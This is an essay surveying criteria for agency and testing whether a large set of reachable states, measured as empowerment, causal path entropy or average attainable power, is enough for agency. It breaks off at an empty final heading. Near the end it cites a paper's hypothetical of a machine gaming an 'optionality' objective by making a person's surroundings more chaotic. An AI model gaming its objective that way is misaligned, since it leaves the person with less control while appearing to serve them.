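# Criteria for agency and goal-directedness, and whether a large set of reachable states is enough

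## What a criterion for agency has to do

Agency is a system's capacity to act on the world in pursuit of something, and an agent is a system with this capacity. Humans are the standard example. Biologists also apply the term "agent" to bacteria, engineers to thermostats and chess programs, and the software industry now to language models that can run code and send messages. They may not all mean the same thing by it. A criterion for agency is a rule that should let us determine, from a description of a system, whether it is an agent, perhaps to what degree, and why.

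Under one family of criteria, a system is an agent if its actions can take it to many different futures. Its reachable set consists of the states that some sequence of its available actions can bring about within a given number of steps. The central question is whether a large reachable set is enough for agency.

Part of the difficulty comes from physics. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, starts by observing that the same laws hold in a volume of space with a human in it and in a volume without one. If the laws fix everything that happens, it is hard to see what the human makes happen. Yet the two volumes plainly differ, and Biehl notes that the one without a human is usually far less dangerous. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) describes this contrast in McGregor's terms, distinguishing an act, which an agent performs, from a mere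 happening, which has purely mechanical causes.

Textbook definitions of agency are of limited help. Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde collected this and several similar definitions and objected that most of them rely on words like "action", "perception" and "goal", which are about as unclear as "agent". They want a definition that fits how scientists and ordinary speakers use the word and is precise enough to apply, and they admit that these two requirements are in tension.

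### Agency, goals, capability and power

Goal-directedness means behaving as if trying to bring about a particular kind of outcome. Some writers equate it with agency, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues did explicitly in 2023, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, which uses causal models to study AI systems. Most others treat it as one part of agency. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, lists five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). He holds that the other four don't contribute to agency without goal-directedness. He gives the example of a robot that selects its movements entirely at random. Strictly speaking, the robot starts its own behaviour and affects the world unaided, but it doesn't seek out or maintain any state, so on Dung's account it is not an agent.

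Capability is how well a system does something, and a very capable system may not be an agent, while a much less capable one may be. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that people do not usually describe image classifiers or AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein structures, as agents. These systems perform very well, but they take no action beyond predicting and categorising. A sponge larva can do little more than swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place to anchor on a reef, yet Chai and Railton are willing to call it a low-grade agent. We also can't tell from a single result whether a system is an agent. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, give the example of poker, where the best player at the table may still lose because of bad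 cards.

Power is how much of the world depends on what a system does. A system can have great power without any goals, as a flood does, or have goals but little power, as a prisoner does. Power and agency are not entirely separate, since Dung's efficacy is a kind of power, and he accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency while remaining agents. But a count of reachable states looks like a measure of power, so the claim that it also measures agency needs an argument.

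### Necessary, sufficient and graded conditions

A condition is necessary for agency if every agent meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is an agent. Biehl looks for entities in patterns whose parts all make one another more probable. He notes that soap bubbles also hold together in this way but are not agents. Holding together may therefore be necessary for agency, but it is not sufficient.

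A criterion is not sufficient for agency if it accepts something that is not an agent (a false positive), and it is not necessary if it rejects something that is (a false negative). So a single clear false positive would refute the claim that a large set of reachable states is sufficient for agency, but would leave open whether every agent needs one.

Kagan and colleagues propose only a necessary condition for agency. They sort systems by how they process information. Class I systems map inputs to outputs without memory. Class II systems have internal states, but the rule by which they combine past and present inputs stays fixed. In Class III systems, the system's earlier activity changes that rule. On their account, only Class III systems can be agents, and some of them may not be.

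Some criteria for agency give a yes or no answer, while others give a degree. MacDermott and colleagues rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, but add that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, has more coherent aims than humans and far fewer options. Dung concludes from cases like this that one system literally has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on at least one, so many pairs cannot be ranked. A criterion can also combine a minimum with a scale. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) first tests whether a system meets a minimum for being an agent, then classifies only those that pass. Graded criteria are still open to counterexamples, since scoring a swinging pendulum above a bacterium would be as bad as a wrong "yes".

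### Two lists of conditions

Drawing on the definitions they collected, Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to a norm. They derive three conditions from this definition.

To be an agent, a system must be an individual that sets its own boundary with its surroundings. Gas in a container fails this test because the container sets the boundary. A pen, a lamp and a table make up a "workplace" only for someone who finds the grouping useful. The argument for this requirement is that if an observer always had to draw the boundary, we would then have to explain the observer's own boundary, and so on without end.

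The system must also be the source of its activity, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. They try two obvious ways of making this exact and find both wanting. Perhaps the agent is whatever supplies the energy; but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and steers with slight movements of its wings. Perhaps the agent is the side whose changes statistically predict the changes in the other; but a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it go through almost the same motion, and gravity dominates both. What they settle on is modulation: at certain times, the agent changes the terms on which it and the environment interact. With $S$ for the state of the agent and $E$ for the state of the environment,

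$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),$$

where $Q$ is the set of conditions on the coupling and $p$ is some part of $Q$. The equations for $S$ and $E$ have the same form, so the asymmetry lies entirely in the equation for $p$, which holds only during some interval $T$. The diver's muscles exchange solid ground for free fall; nothing comparable happens in the person who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that this formal treatment is incomplete.

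Finally, there must be a norm, so that something counts as failure for the system itself. A cell can fail to keep its own chemistry going, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey gravity. On this account, the most basic norms come from the cell's kind of failure. Five cases from the same account show how its conditions apply.

| Case | An individual? | Source of the activity? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
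|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming up a chemical gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No row could lack only individuality, because the other two conditions presuppose an individual. Barandiaran and colleagues call the three conditions necessary and jointly sufficient. Their argument for sufficiency is thin. They find it very difficult to conceive of a system that meets all three conditions and is not an agent. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) later restates the contrast, replacing events with actions, laws with norms and equilibria with goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) counts adaptivity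 separately from norms, making four conditions, and argues that each depends on how an observer chooses to describe the system.

MacDermott and colleagues begin their list with the example of a man and his sprinkler. Mr Jones has degrees of freedom because he can water the lawn or not, and he has influence because watering makes the grass greener. He also shows adaptation, because he waters in order to make the grass greener. If the lawn were replanted with a variety that needs less water, he would probably water less. MacDermott and colleagues consider adaptation the most important of the three and divide it into speed, effectiveness, robustness (which changes in the environment the system can cope with) and retargetability (which changes of goal it can take on). Coherence (how similar the goal is from one decision to the next) and self-preservation bring the total to eight dimensions. They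 also add separation from the environment, for instance by a skin or a cell wall, and how much the agent perceives.

The two lists overlap a good deal, but they differ most deeply on where the goal comes from. MacDermott and colleagues require only that a system act as if it had preferences, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues require a norm that the system's own organisation generates or sustains. I suspect this difference explains much of the disagreement about machines. Counting reachable states roughly measures degrees of freedom and influence, as does computing empowerment, the greatest amount of information that a system's actions can carry into its later state, but neither obviously measures adaptation.

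### States, actions, information and chaos

The formal criteria share a few concepts, most of which can be illustrated with a toy example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a corridor of five squares.

A state is a full description of the system at a moment, here the number of the square that the robot occupies. An action is one of the options open to the system, here left, right or stay. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action based on what the system has observed, such as "go right if there is dust ahead, otherwise toss a coin". A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for each present state and action, and a reward. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, earlier history does not change those probabilities. If the wheels slip one time in ten, then "right" on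 square 2 leads to square 3 with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot on square 2 with probability 0.1. The reward might be one point for each moment the robot spends at a charger on square 5.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, $I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$, where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once you know $X$. Suppose the robot stands on the middle square and picks left or right by a fair coin toss. If its wheels grip perfectly, the action determines the next square and provides 1 bit of information about it. If the wheels have come loose and a draught blows the robot left or right with equal odds, the next square still has 1 bit of entropy,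 but the action provides 0 bits of information about it. The spread of futures is the same in both cases, but the robot has control over which future it gets only when its wheels grip.

An intervention sets a variable or changes a mechanism from outside to see what else changes. If someone holds a lit match under a thermostat's sensor in a cold room, the heater switches off, which shows that the sensor's reading controls the heater. A record of temperatures and heater activity could not show this as directly. Replacing the heater with a cooler would be an intervention on a mechanism.

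A chaotic process is deterministic, so its present state fixes its next one, but tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The simplest example is the doubling map, which takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and keeps only the fractional part:

$$x_{n+1}=2x_n \bmod 1.$$

Starting from 0.1, the sequence runs 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6. Starting from 0.101, it runs 0.202, 0.404, 0.808, 0.616. The gap doubles at every step, and after eight steps the two values are 0.6 and 0.856. In binary, each step shifts the digits one place to the left and drops the one that crosses the point. Someone who knows only the first ten binary digits of the starting number therefore knows nothing about where the process will be after ten steps, even though the exact starting number determines the answer.

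### Seven test cases

Any criterion can look good on examples chosen to suit it, so it helps to test every criterion on the same cases: a rock, a thermostat, a double pendulum, a pendulum kicked at random, a bacterium climbing a chemical gradient, a chess program and a language model with tools. Our starting evidence is ordinary judgement about these cases, which is more reliable for some than for others. Dung cites research in which superficial features, such as physical appearance, strongly influence whether people attribute mental states to AI systems. Conflict with ordinary judgement should therefore count heavily against a criterion in clear cases but only a little in disputed ones.

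A criterion for agency has to exclude rocks, which nobody thinks are agents. This takes some care because, as Abel and colleagues observe, one can always credit a rock with a goal, such as rolling downhill or convincing all observers that it is a rock. The criterion therefore needs a reason to dismiss such goals as trivial.

The double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, is just as clearly not an agent. Given a strong enough push, it moves chaotically, and a small error in measuring its starting position soon makes any forecast unreliable. The kicked pendulum is a single rod that receives random blows. Its future is open because of chance, whereas the double pendulum's is open only to someone with imperfect measurements, so a criterion might classify one correctly and not the other. Neither is trying to bring anything about. Chai and Railton similarly judge that a grain of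 sand tossed around by a current is a fundamentally different kind of thing from a swimming larva, even if their paths look alike.

People disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. Russell and Norvig class it as a simple reflex agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the word for systems that represent possible courses of action, assess the consequences and choose between them, which a thermostat does not do. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* rejects it because it only compares the temperature with a setpoint and never weighs what the difference means in its situation. Kagan and colleagues also reject it, but their reasons are inconsistent. They put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, an engineer's name for the same device, in Class II. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) places it at the bottom of a scale, as a reactive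 system with no model of outcomes beyond what its design implies. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), the answer depends on what we include. A finished thermostat does not qualify by itself, because it does not adapt to a change in what the heater does. But its designers would have built it differently had they known of the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does qualify. Given this disagreement, I would not reject a criterion solely because of how it classifies thermostats.

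The bacterium senses the concentration of a nutrient and changes the rotation of its flagella, the filaments that propel it, so that on average it drifts towards more food. Barandiaran and colleagues treat it as a plain case of agency, even though it can't sense its own position in space, only a signal that rises and falls. Dung accepts that it is goal-directed in a minimal sense. Those who require an agent to compare options would say that a single cell is an agent only in a loose sense.

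A chess program is easier to predict if we suppose that it wants to capture the queen, and Dung considers this enough for minimal goal-directedness. A pocket calculator does not qualify, because it does not keep seeking out or maintaining any state. Barandiaran and colleagues would presumably answer that the norm of winning comes from the program's designers and that nothing is at stake for the program if it loses.

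Judgments about whether language models are agents have quickly become dated. Dung judged that a model which only outputs text lacks efficacy, and that ChatGPT lacks autonomy because it waits for a prompt, but he made an exception for augmented models. Tools augment a model by running some of its output as commands that search the web, change files or operate instruments. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agentic systems as persistent, autonomous and goal-directed, and as working in open environments, where their effects may be hard to undo. Computer scientists now routinely call these systems agents, but it is much less clear whether they are agents in the sense of *Defining Agency*. Chai and Railton note that humans still specify most of the goals, while the system is free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. Barandiaran and colleagues allow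 a norm to come from outside, as social norms do, provided that the individual makes the norm its own and that success or failure has some effect on the individual. It is hard to say what would meet either condition in a language model.

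## Counting the states a system can reach

A rock on a hillside stays in one place unless something disturbs it. A goat on the same hillside could be in any of thousands of places within the hour, depending on what it does. Under the reachability criterion, this difference makes the goat an agent and the rock not one.

Another argument for the criterion is that having options helps with almost any goal. *Empowerment*, a survey of the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), gives the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open and without having compared a whole life with a corkscrew to one without. Most people would also rather be rich, healthy and free than poor, ill and imprisoned. Salge and colleagues think these are all cases of preparedness. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, by Jung, Polani and Stone (2012),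 gives the example of a goalkeeper who knows nothing about the penalty taker and so stands in the middle of the goal. Players of the board game Othello made a strategic breakthrough when they discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced the concept in *Empowerment*, where they also give examples of living things gaining options: more sugar around a bacterium lets it live longer and so reach more places, higher rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. They argue that death is too sparse a signal for a species to evolve the right response to every situation, so animals would benefit from a general sense of how good a situation is, which the number of options might provide.

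These examples support the claim that agents have many options and the separate claim that agents benefit from seeking them. A criterion that counts states relies only on the first claim.

### From reachable sets to empowerment

In a deterministic world, the set of states that a system can reach from state $s$ in $n$ steps is

$$R_n(s)=\{s' : \text{some sequence of actions } a_1,\dots,a_n \text{ leads from } s \text{ to } s'\}.$$

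The simplest measure is the size of this set, $|R_n(s)|$. Counting actions instead would be worse because, as Klyubin and colleagues point out, different actions may have the same result. A prisoner with a hundred buttons that do nothing has a hundred actions but can reach only one state. Counting states is also a problem when the same action can have different results. If a button drops a ball into a roulette wheel, it isn't clear whether we should say that the person pressing it can reach every pocket.

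Klyubin and colleagues take their solution from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A channel links a signal that someone sends to a signal that someone else receives, perhaps with noise in between. Its capacity is the greatest mutual information between the two signals, over all the ways in which the sender could choose what to send. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as the signal sent and its later sensor reading as the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

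$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S_{t+n}\mid s).$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions chosen in advance, $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent senses after carrying them out, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions on the sequences. Empowerment is zero if the agent's actions don't affect what it will sense.

Salge and colleagues define the channel by interventions on the actions, because mutual information is symmetric and does not show causation. A barometer's needle carries information about tomorrow's rain, but turning the needle by hand does not change the weather, so under this definition the needle has no empowerment over the rain.

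The count also depends on what the sensor registers. Turning a page with the left hand or the right gives the same result if we look only at which page is open, but two different results if we include what the reader feels. Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that the agent can perceive. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive any consequence, this adds nothing to your empowerment, even though a neurosurgeon may notice the firing.

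In a discrete deterministic world, empowerment is exactly the logarithm of the number of reachable states. The proof that Salge and colleagues give is short. It starts from $I(A^n;S)=H(S)-H(S\mid A^n)$. Because the world is deterministic, someone who knows the actions also knows the outcome, so $H(S\mid A^n)=0$ and what remains to be maximised is $H(S)$. The outcome always lies in $R_n(s)$, and a variable with $|R_n(s)|$ possible values has an entropy of at most $\log_2|R_n(s)|$, which it attains only when all the values are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely: for each reachable state, pick one action sequence that leads there, and give each of these sequences the probability $1/|R_n(s)|$. Hence

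$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\log_2|R_n(s)|.$$

The step that fails in a noisy world is $H(S\mid A^n)=0$.

### A five-by-five grid

Suppose a robot stands on a grid of 25 cells. At each step, it can stay or move north, south, east or west. If it moves against the outer wall, it remains where it is. Its sensor registers exactly which cell it occupies.

From the centre, two steps can take the robot to any of 13 cells: the centre itself, its four neighbours and the eight cells at a distance of two. Its two-step empowerment is $\log_2 13\approx 3.70$ bits. From a corner, it can reach only six cells, which gives $\log_2 6\approx 2.58$ bits. The number of steps affects the comparison a great deal:

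| Steps | Centre | Middle of an edge | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |
| 4 | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 19 cells, 4.25 bits | 15 cells, 3.91 bits |
| 8 | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |

With eight steps, the robot can get anywhere from anywhere, and the count no longer distinguishes between positions at all.

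Suppose the robot's controls fail, and each step moves it to one of the 25 cells with equal probability, whatever action it selects. It can now land on any of the 25 cells after one step, more than the 13 that the working robot could reach from the centre in two. But as with the vacuum cleaner whose wheels had come loose, the action provides no information about the outcome. The mutual information is $4.64-4.64=0$ bits however the robot chooses its actions, so empowerment is zero.

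In an intermediate case, the robot's controls work, but half the time a gust of wind carries it to a random cell at the end of its two steps. All 25 cells are again possible, and two-step empowerment from the centre is about 1.27 bits, equivalent to a deterministic choice between 2.4 cells. Jung and colleagues accordingly describe empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of states that an agent can induce. They computed it for a taxi on a five-by-five grid with some internal walls, where one move in five went in a random direction. Over three steps, the values ran from about 1.55 to 2.75 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or roughly 5 to 16 effective states. Central locations scored high and corners low, but a waiting passenger raised a cell's empowerment. Jung and colleagues had not programmed passengers to matter; the cell gained empowerment because the taxi could do something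 there that it couldn't do elsewhere.

"Reachable" can mean either that a state might occur or that the system can bring it about. In the deterministic grid, both meanings give the same set of states, because the robot's actions are the only source of variation. The reachability criterion is plausible only with the second meaning, since otherwise anything that could end up in many states by chance would qualify.

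Even then, someone has to decide what counts as the system's action. Tsiokos (2026) built two small test cases in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* to show how this can go wrong. In one, the system has only one available action, so it has zero empowerment over any number of steps, however active it looks. In the other, an outside schedule drives the changes. The correct model gives this system zero empowerment, but it appears to have 1 bit if the modeller mistakes the schedule for the system's own choice. The same mistake would make our rock count as an agent. We say the rock has one future because we list no actions for it, but if we listed the wind's possible pushes as its actions, it would have many.

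The count also depends on how precisely states are measured. In a continuous deterministic simulation, any two actions will usually lead to slightly different states, so empowerment is at its maximum everywhere. Jung and colleagues add a little random noise to represent the limited precision of real sensors and motors. The choice of precision matters far more in chaotic systems, which magnify tiny differences.

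Agents that choose actions by counting futures can also behave differently from agents that choose by computing empowerment. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated a flock of 125 agents, each maximising its own empowerment and treating the others' actions as noise. The flock split into two bands heading in opposite directions. In earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, agents that maximised the number of distinct views they could reach flew together in one direction. The two sets of agents also had different sensors, so the formulas may not fully explain the difference in behaviour.

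### Potential and effective empowerment

Empowerment concerns what an agent could do. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call this potential empowerment and contrast it with effective empowerment, the mutual information that a particular way of behaving achieves. The distinction goes back to a 2011 thesis by Philippe Capdepuy. In Ji and colleagues' example, a hiker at the top of a mountain with many trails leading down has high potential empowerment. Effective empowerment measures the control the hiker exercises by setting off down one trail or another.

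In the grid, suppose the robot starts at the centre and picks one of the 25 two-step sequences with equal probability. Five of the sequences return it to the centre, but only one leads to each of the four farthest cells. Because the final positions are not equally likely, its actions carry about 3.54 bits of information into its final position, slightly less than the 3.70 bits they could carry.

Ji and colleagues change the original definition in two ways. The agent chooses among "skills", policies that can react to what happens along the way, rather than action sequences fixed in advance. They also look at the state after a random time, rather than after a fixed number of steps, and a discount factor controls the average length of that time. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) also lets the agent react, but measures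 its influence on the whole path rather than on the path's end. In a deterministic world, this influence is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths. Over two steps, our grid has 25 such paths from the centre (4.64 bits) and 11 from a corner (3.46 bits).

Researchers had long noticed that highly empowered states tend to be central ones, like the middle of the grid, but according to Ji and colleagues nobody had proved a general connection. Their main theorem is

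$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)=\min_{q}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s_0)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

$\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ contains every distribution over future states that some policy can produce from $s_0$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one distribution is from another. The distribution $q$ that minimises the distance to the farthest member of the set is the set's centre. The minimum distance is the set's radius, which equals the potential empowerment.

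The two-step grid shows why this agrees with the count. From the centre, the robot can guarantee ending on any one of 13 cells. The distribution equally far from all 13 guaranteed outcomes gives each cell a probability of 1/13. Its distance from each outcome is $\log_2 13$, the same 3.70 bits as before. The theorem also applies to noisy and continuous worlds, where counting reachable states may not be possible.

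Centrality here depends on which futures are available, so an empowered state need not be in the middle of the floor. In one simulation by Ji and colleagues, a key at the top of a hallway gave access to parts of the grid that were otherwise closed. An agent that maximised potential empowerment fetched the key first and then went to the middle. In another, with a wall and a narrow door, the door became the most empowered place once the agent looked far enough ahead. Ji and colleagues explain this with a second result, that in discrete worlds empowerment also measures how much sooner an agent reaches future states if it commits to one skill instead of picking a new one at random for each attempt. Someone standing in a doorway gains a lot by committing to left or right. The same paper reports mixed results on whether such positions help with an actual task.

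### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, tried to get intelligent-looking behaviour from physics by a similar route. An entropic force is a familiar idea. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its molecules have more possible arrangements when it is slack. Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced present arrangements with future paths. They defined the causal path entropy of a state $X$ as

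$$S_c(X,\tau)=-k_B\int \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\mathcal{D}x(t),$$

where the integral runs over all the paths that the system might take from that state during a time $\tau$, and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. The force pushes the system in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest:

$$F(X_0,\tau)=T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\big|_{X_0}.$$

The "causal path temperature" $T_c$ sets the strength of the force. The force vanishes if the system and its surroundings are deterministic, because only one path is then possible. Wissner-Gross and Freer therefore added random thermal kicks.

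Wissner-Gross and Freer ran four simulations. In the first, a particle in a box moved to the centre. In the second, a cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and kept it balanced, though the force acted only on the cart. In the third, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc stuck inside. In the fourth, two discs in separate compartments lined up and pulled down on two handles at the same time, which brought an object within reach. The researchers compared the last two simulations to tests of tool use and cooperation in animals, and suggested that adaptive behaviour in general might come from physical agents maximising the diversity of their accessible futures.

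Kappen (2013) argued in *Comment* that the stated formula cannot produce the simpler results. In discrete time, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. Each step lands in a bell-shaped distribution centred on the point where the system's own dynamics would carry it, and the entropy of that distribution depends on its width, not its centre. If the random kicks are equally strong everywhere, as they were in these simulations, every starting point has the same path entropy. Path entropy then rises in no direction, so the force is zero. Walls that absorbed the particle could change this, but Wissner-Gross and Freer specified elastic walls, which only reflect the paths. In continuous time, the path entropy is infinite, and a finite substitute would need a reference process that they did not specify.

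Kappen conceded that his argument may fail if some of the system's variables are hidden, so the theory might still hold for the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not for the particle or the pole. He objected that the published theory doesn't explain why the simulated objects moved as they did, but he did not dispute the reported movements. Canessa's (2013) *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces* called the claim about maximising the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

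Another worry is where the force comes from. The science writer Philip Ball (2013) noted that the researchers simply imposed it, and that nothing in the particles' situation explained why they would follow it. He also reported the researchers' suggestion that natural selection might favour such a force in evolving systems. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) interprets the principle as an assumption that we are as uncertain as possible about which path the agent will take. On that reading, the entropy measures an observer's ignorance and need not correspond to anything the agent can control.

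The formulas differ in the same way. Causal path entropy has no variable for the system's actions, so it corresponds to $H(S)$ in the definition of empowerment, with nothing subtracted for noise. On the grid with broken controls, it would be at its maximum, while empowerment is zero. Causal path entropy is the wrong quantity for a criterion of agency because it measures what may happen.

### Power as average attainable value

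Alexander Turner and his co-authors start from goals instead of information. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible goals, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

$$\mathrm{Power}_{\mathcal{D}}(s)\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

A reward function $R$, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, represents a goal. $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, that any policy can achieve starting from $s$. The formula subtracts the current state's reward because the agent receives it whatever it does next.

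The link to counting is clear if every cell of the grid has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the robot receives only the reward of the cell it occupies after two steps. The highest of $n$ such rewards is on average $n/(n+1)$. The centre, with 13 reachable cells, has an average attainable value of 13/14, or about 0.93, and a corner has 6/7, or about 0.86. A rock, which can reach only its own cell, gets 0.5. A robot with broken controls also gets 0.5, because no choice improves its expected reward. On both power and empowerment, 25 futures reached by accident score no higher than a single future.

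They can disagree when some goals are more likely than others. If only the six cells nearest one corner can carry a reward, that corner still scores 0.86, but the centre drops to 0.75 because the robot can reach only three of those cells from there. Empowerment does not change, because it ignores how likely each goal is.

According to Ji and colleagues, the main result of Turner's group is that optimal agents prefer actions that leave many future options, given certain symmetries in the environment and uncertainty about the reward. This is a precise version of the corkscrew argument. If a system pursues some goal well, we can often expect it to keep its options open, but it does not follow that a system with many options is pursuing a goal.

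### The position and its occupant

All of these quantities are properties of a state, given the environment's dynamics and a list of possible actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, say that an agent's possible futures are essentially a property of the environment's dynamics and do not depend on the agent's history. They also do not depend on its policy, because the maximum in the definition assumes that the controller is free to choose anything. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* describes the maximising policy as a way to score the state, not a model of what the human will do.

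Three robots with identical wheels stand at the centre of the grid. One always drives to a charger two cells away, one moves at random, and one has a program that only ever outputs "stay". All three have a two-step empowerment of 3.70 bits, because the measure leaves out the controller and so gives every occupant of the position the same score. If we count the program as part of the dynamics, the third robot can no longer reach 13 cells, but neither can the robot that seeks the charger. Each robot's program fixes its path, so it has one future, like the rock, and scores zero, as does every deterministic system.

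Empowerment does describe the occupant's equipment. In the dark, eyes add nothing to an animal's empowerment unless it can also produce light. Empowerment averaged over many positions could be used to compare bodies, and Salge and colleagues suggest that evolution tends to increase it. In Tsiokos's simulations, median empowerment also rose with the system's skill, from 0.73 to 1.34 bits. These findings describe what a body or a skill makes possible, and a random controller could have the same body.

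Effective empowerment ranks the three robots in the wrong order, even though it looks like a better candidate because it depends on what the system actually does. The robot that moves at random scores 3.54 bits. The robot that drives to the charger is the only one with a destination, but it scores zero because its actions from the centre never vary and so carry no information. The robot that never moves also scores zero.

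A defender of the criterion could require a system to seek options rather than just have them. Salge and colleagues propose that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. If a system reliably reached highly empowered states, and found another route when we blocked the first, we would learn something about the system as well as its position. But the criterion would then concern how the system behaves towards an outcome, and the number of reachable states would matter only as a description of that outcome. Moving towards such states would not settle whether the system is an agent either. The particle that Wissner-Gross and Freer put in a box moved to the place with the most room around it because they had added a force to push it there.

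## Why chaotic processes defeat the count

A freely swinging double pendulum seems to have a great many possible futures. If we release it several times from almost the same position, its motions soon become very different. On a loose reading of the reachability criterion, the pendulum would therefore count as an agent, which is clearly a false positive.

But each film begins from a slightly different state. From any one exact state, an undisturbed pendulum follows a single path. It has no motor, and therefore no actions to choose between, so $R_n(s)$ contains exactly one state for every $n$ and the pendulum's empowerment is $\log_2 1=0$ bits. There seem to be many futures only because an observer can't measure the starting position exactly.

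Under the doubling map, an observer who knows only the first ten binary digits of the starting number loses one bit of knowledge about the state at each step and has none left after ten steps. At every step, the process can still reach only one state from its actual starting point.

The randomly kicked pendulum also scores zero, because it doesn't choose the kicks. So on the strict reading, the criterion correctly excludes both pendulums, but only because we list no actions for them, as with the rock and the wind. If we listed the kicks as the pendulum's own actions, its count would rise.

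### Three stars and a Rubik's cube

The criterion has more trouble when something can act on a chaotic process. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023) makes this objection. It was an anonymous entry in the Agency Challenge, a competition for research on preserving human agency in dealings with AI. Filip Sondej very probably wrote it, since its code links lead to the GitHub account "filyp", which also hosts the code for *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

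The paper calls the number of states an agent can reach its "optionality". In its example, three stars orbit one another, and a person has a limited amount of energy to push them around. Because the system is chaotic, tiny pushes can lead to many different arrangements in the distant future. The person knows that each push will have some effect, but can't predict which arrangement it will lead to. So the reachable set is vast, but the person can't choose among the states in it.

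The other example is a Rubik's cube held by someone who has never learned to solve it. The paper gives 94 as the number of moves needed to reach any state, although mathematicians had already shown that 20 are enough if a half turn counts as one move. The cube has about $4.3\times10^{19}$ states, so over enough moves the holder's empowerment is about 65 bits, whether they are a champion or a beginner.

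*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* concludes that someone could game optionality by making the world more chaotic. For example, a machine tasked with maximizing the number of states a person can reach could make the person's surroundings more sensitive to every movement. The person would then have more possible futures but less control over which one occurs. The paper also objects that optionality includes options nobody wants, such as the astronomically many ways to rearrange the sand in a desert. This is a separate objection because it would apply even if the person could arrange the sand exactly as they pleased.

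The stars and the cube are difficult for different reasons. A beginner can see every sticker on the cube, and each turn has a simple, fixed effect, but the beginner has no way to find the right sequence of turns among an enormous number of wrong ones. With the stars, even a perfect method of calculation fails if their positions are measured too coarsely.

### Nudging the doubling map

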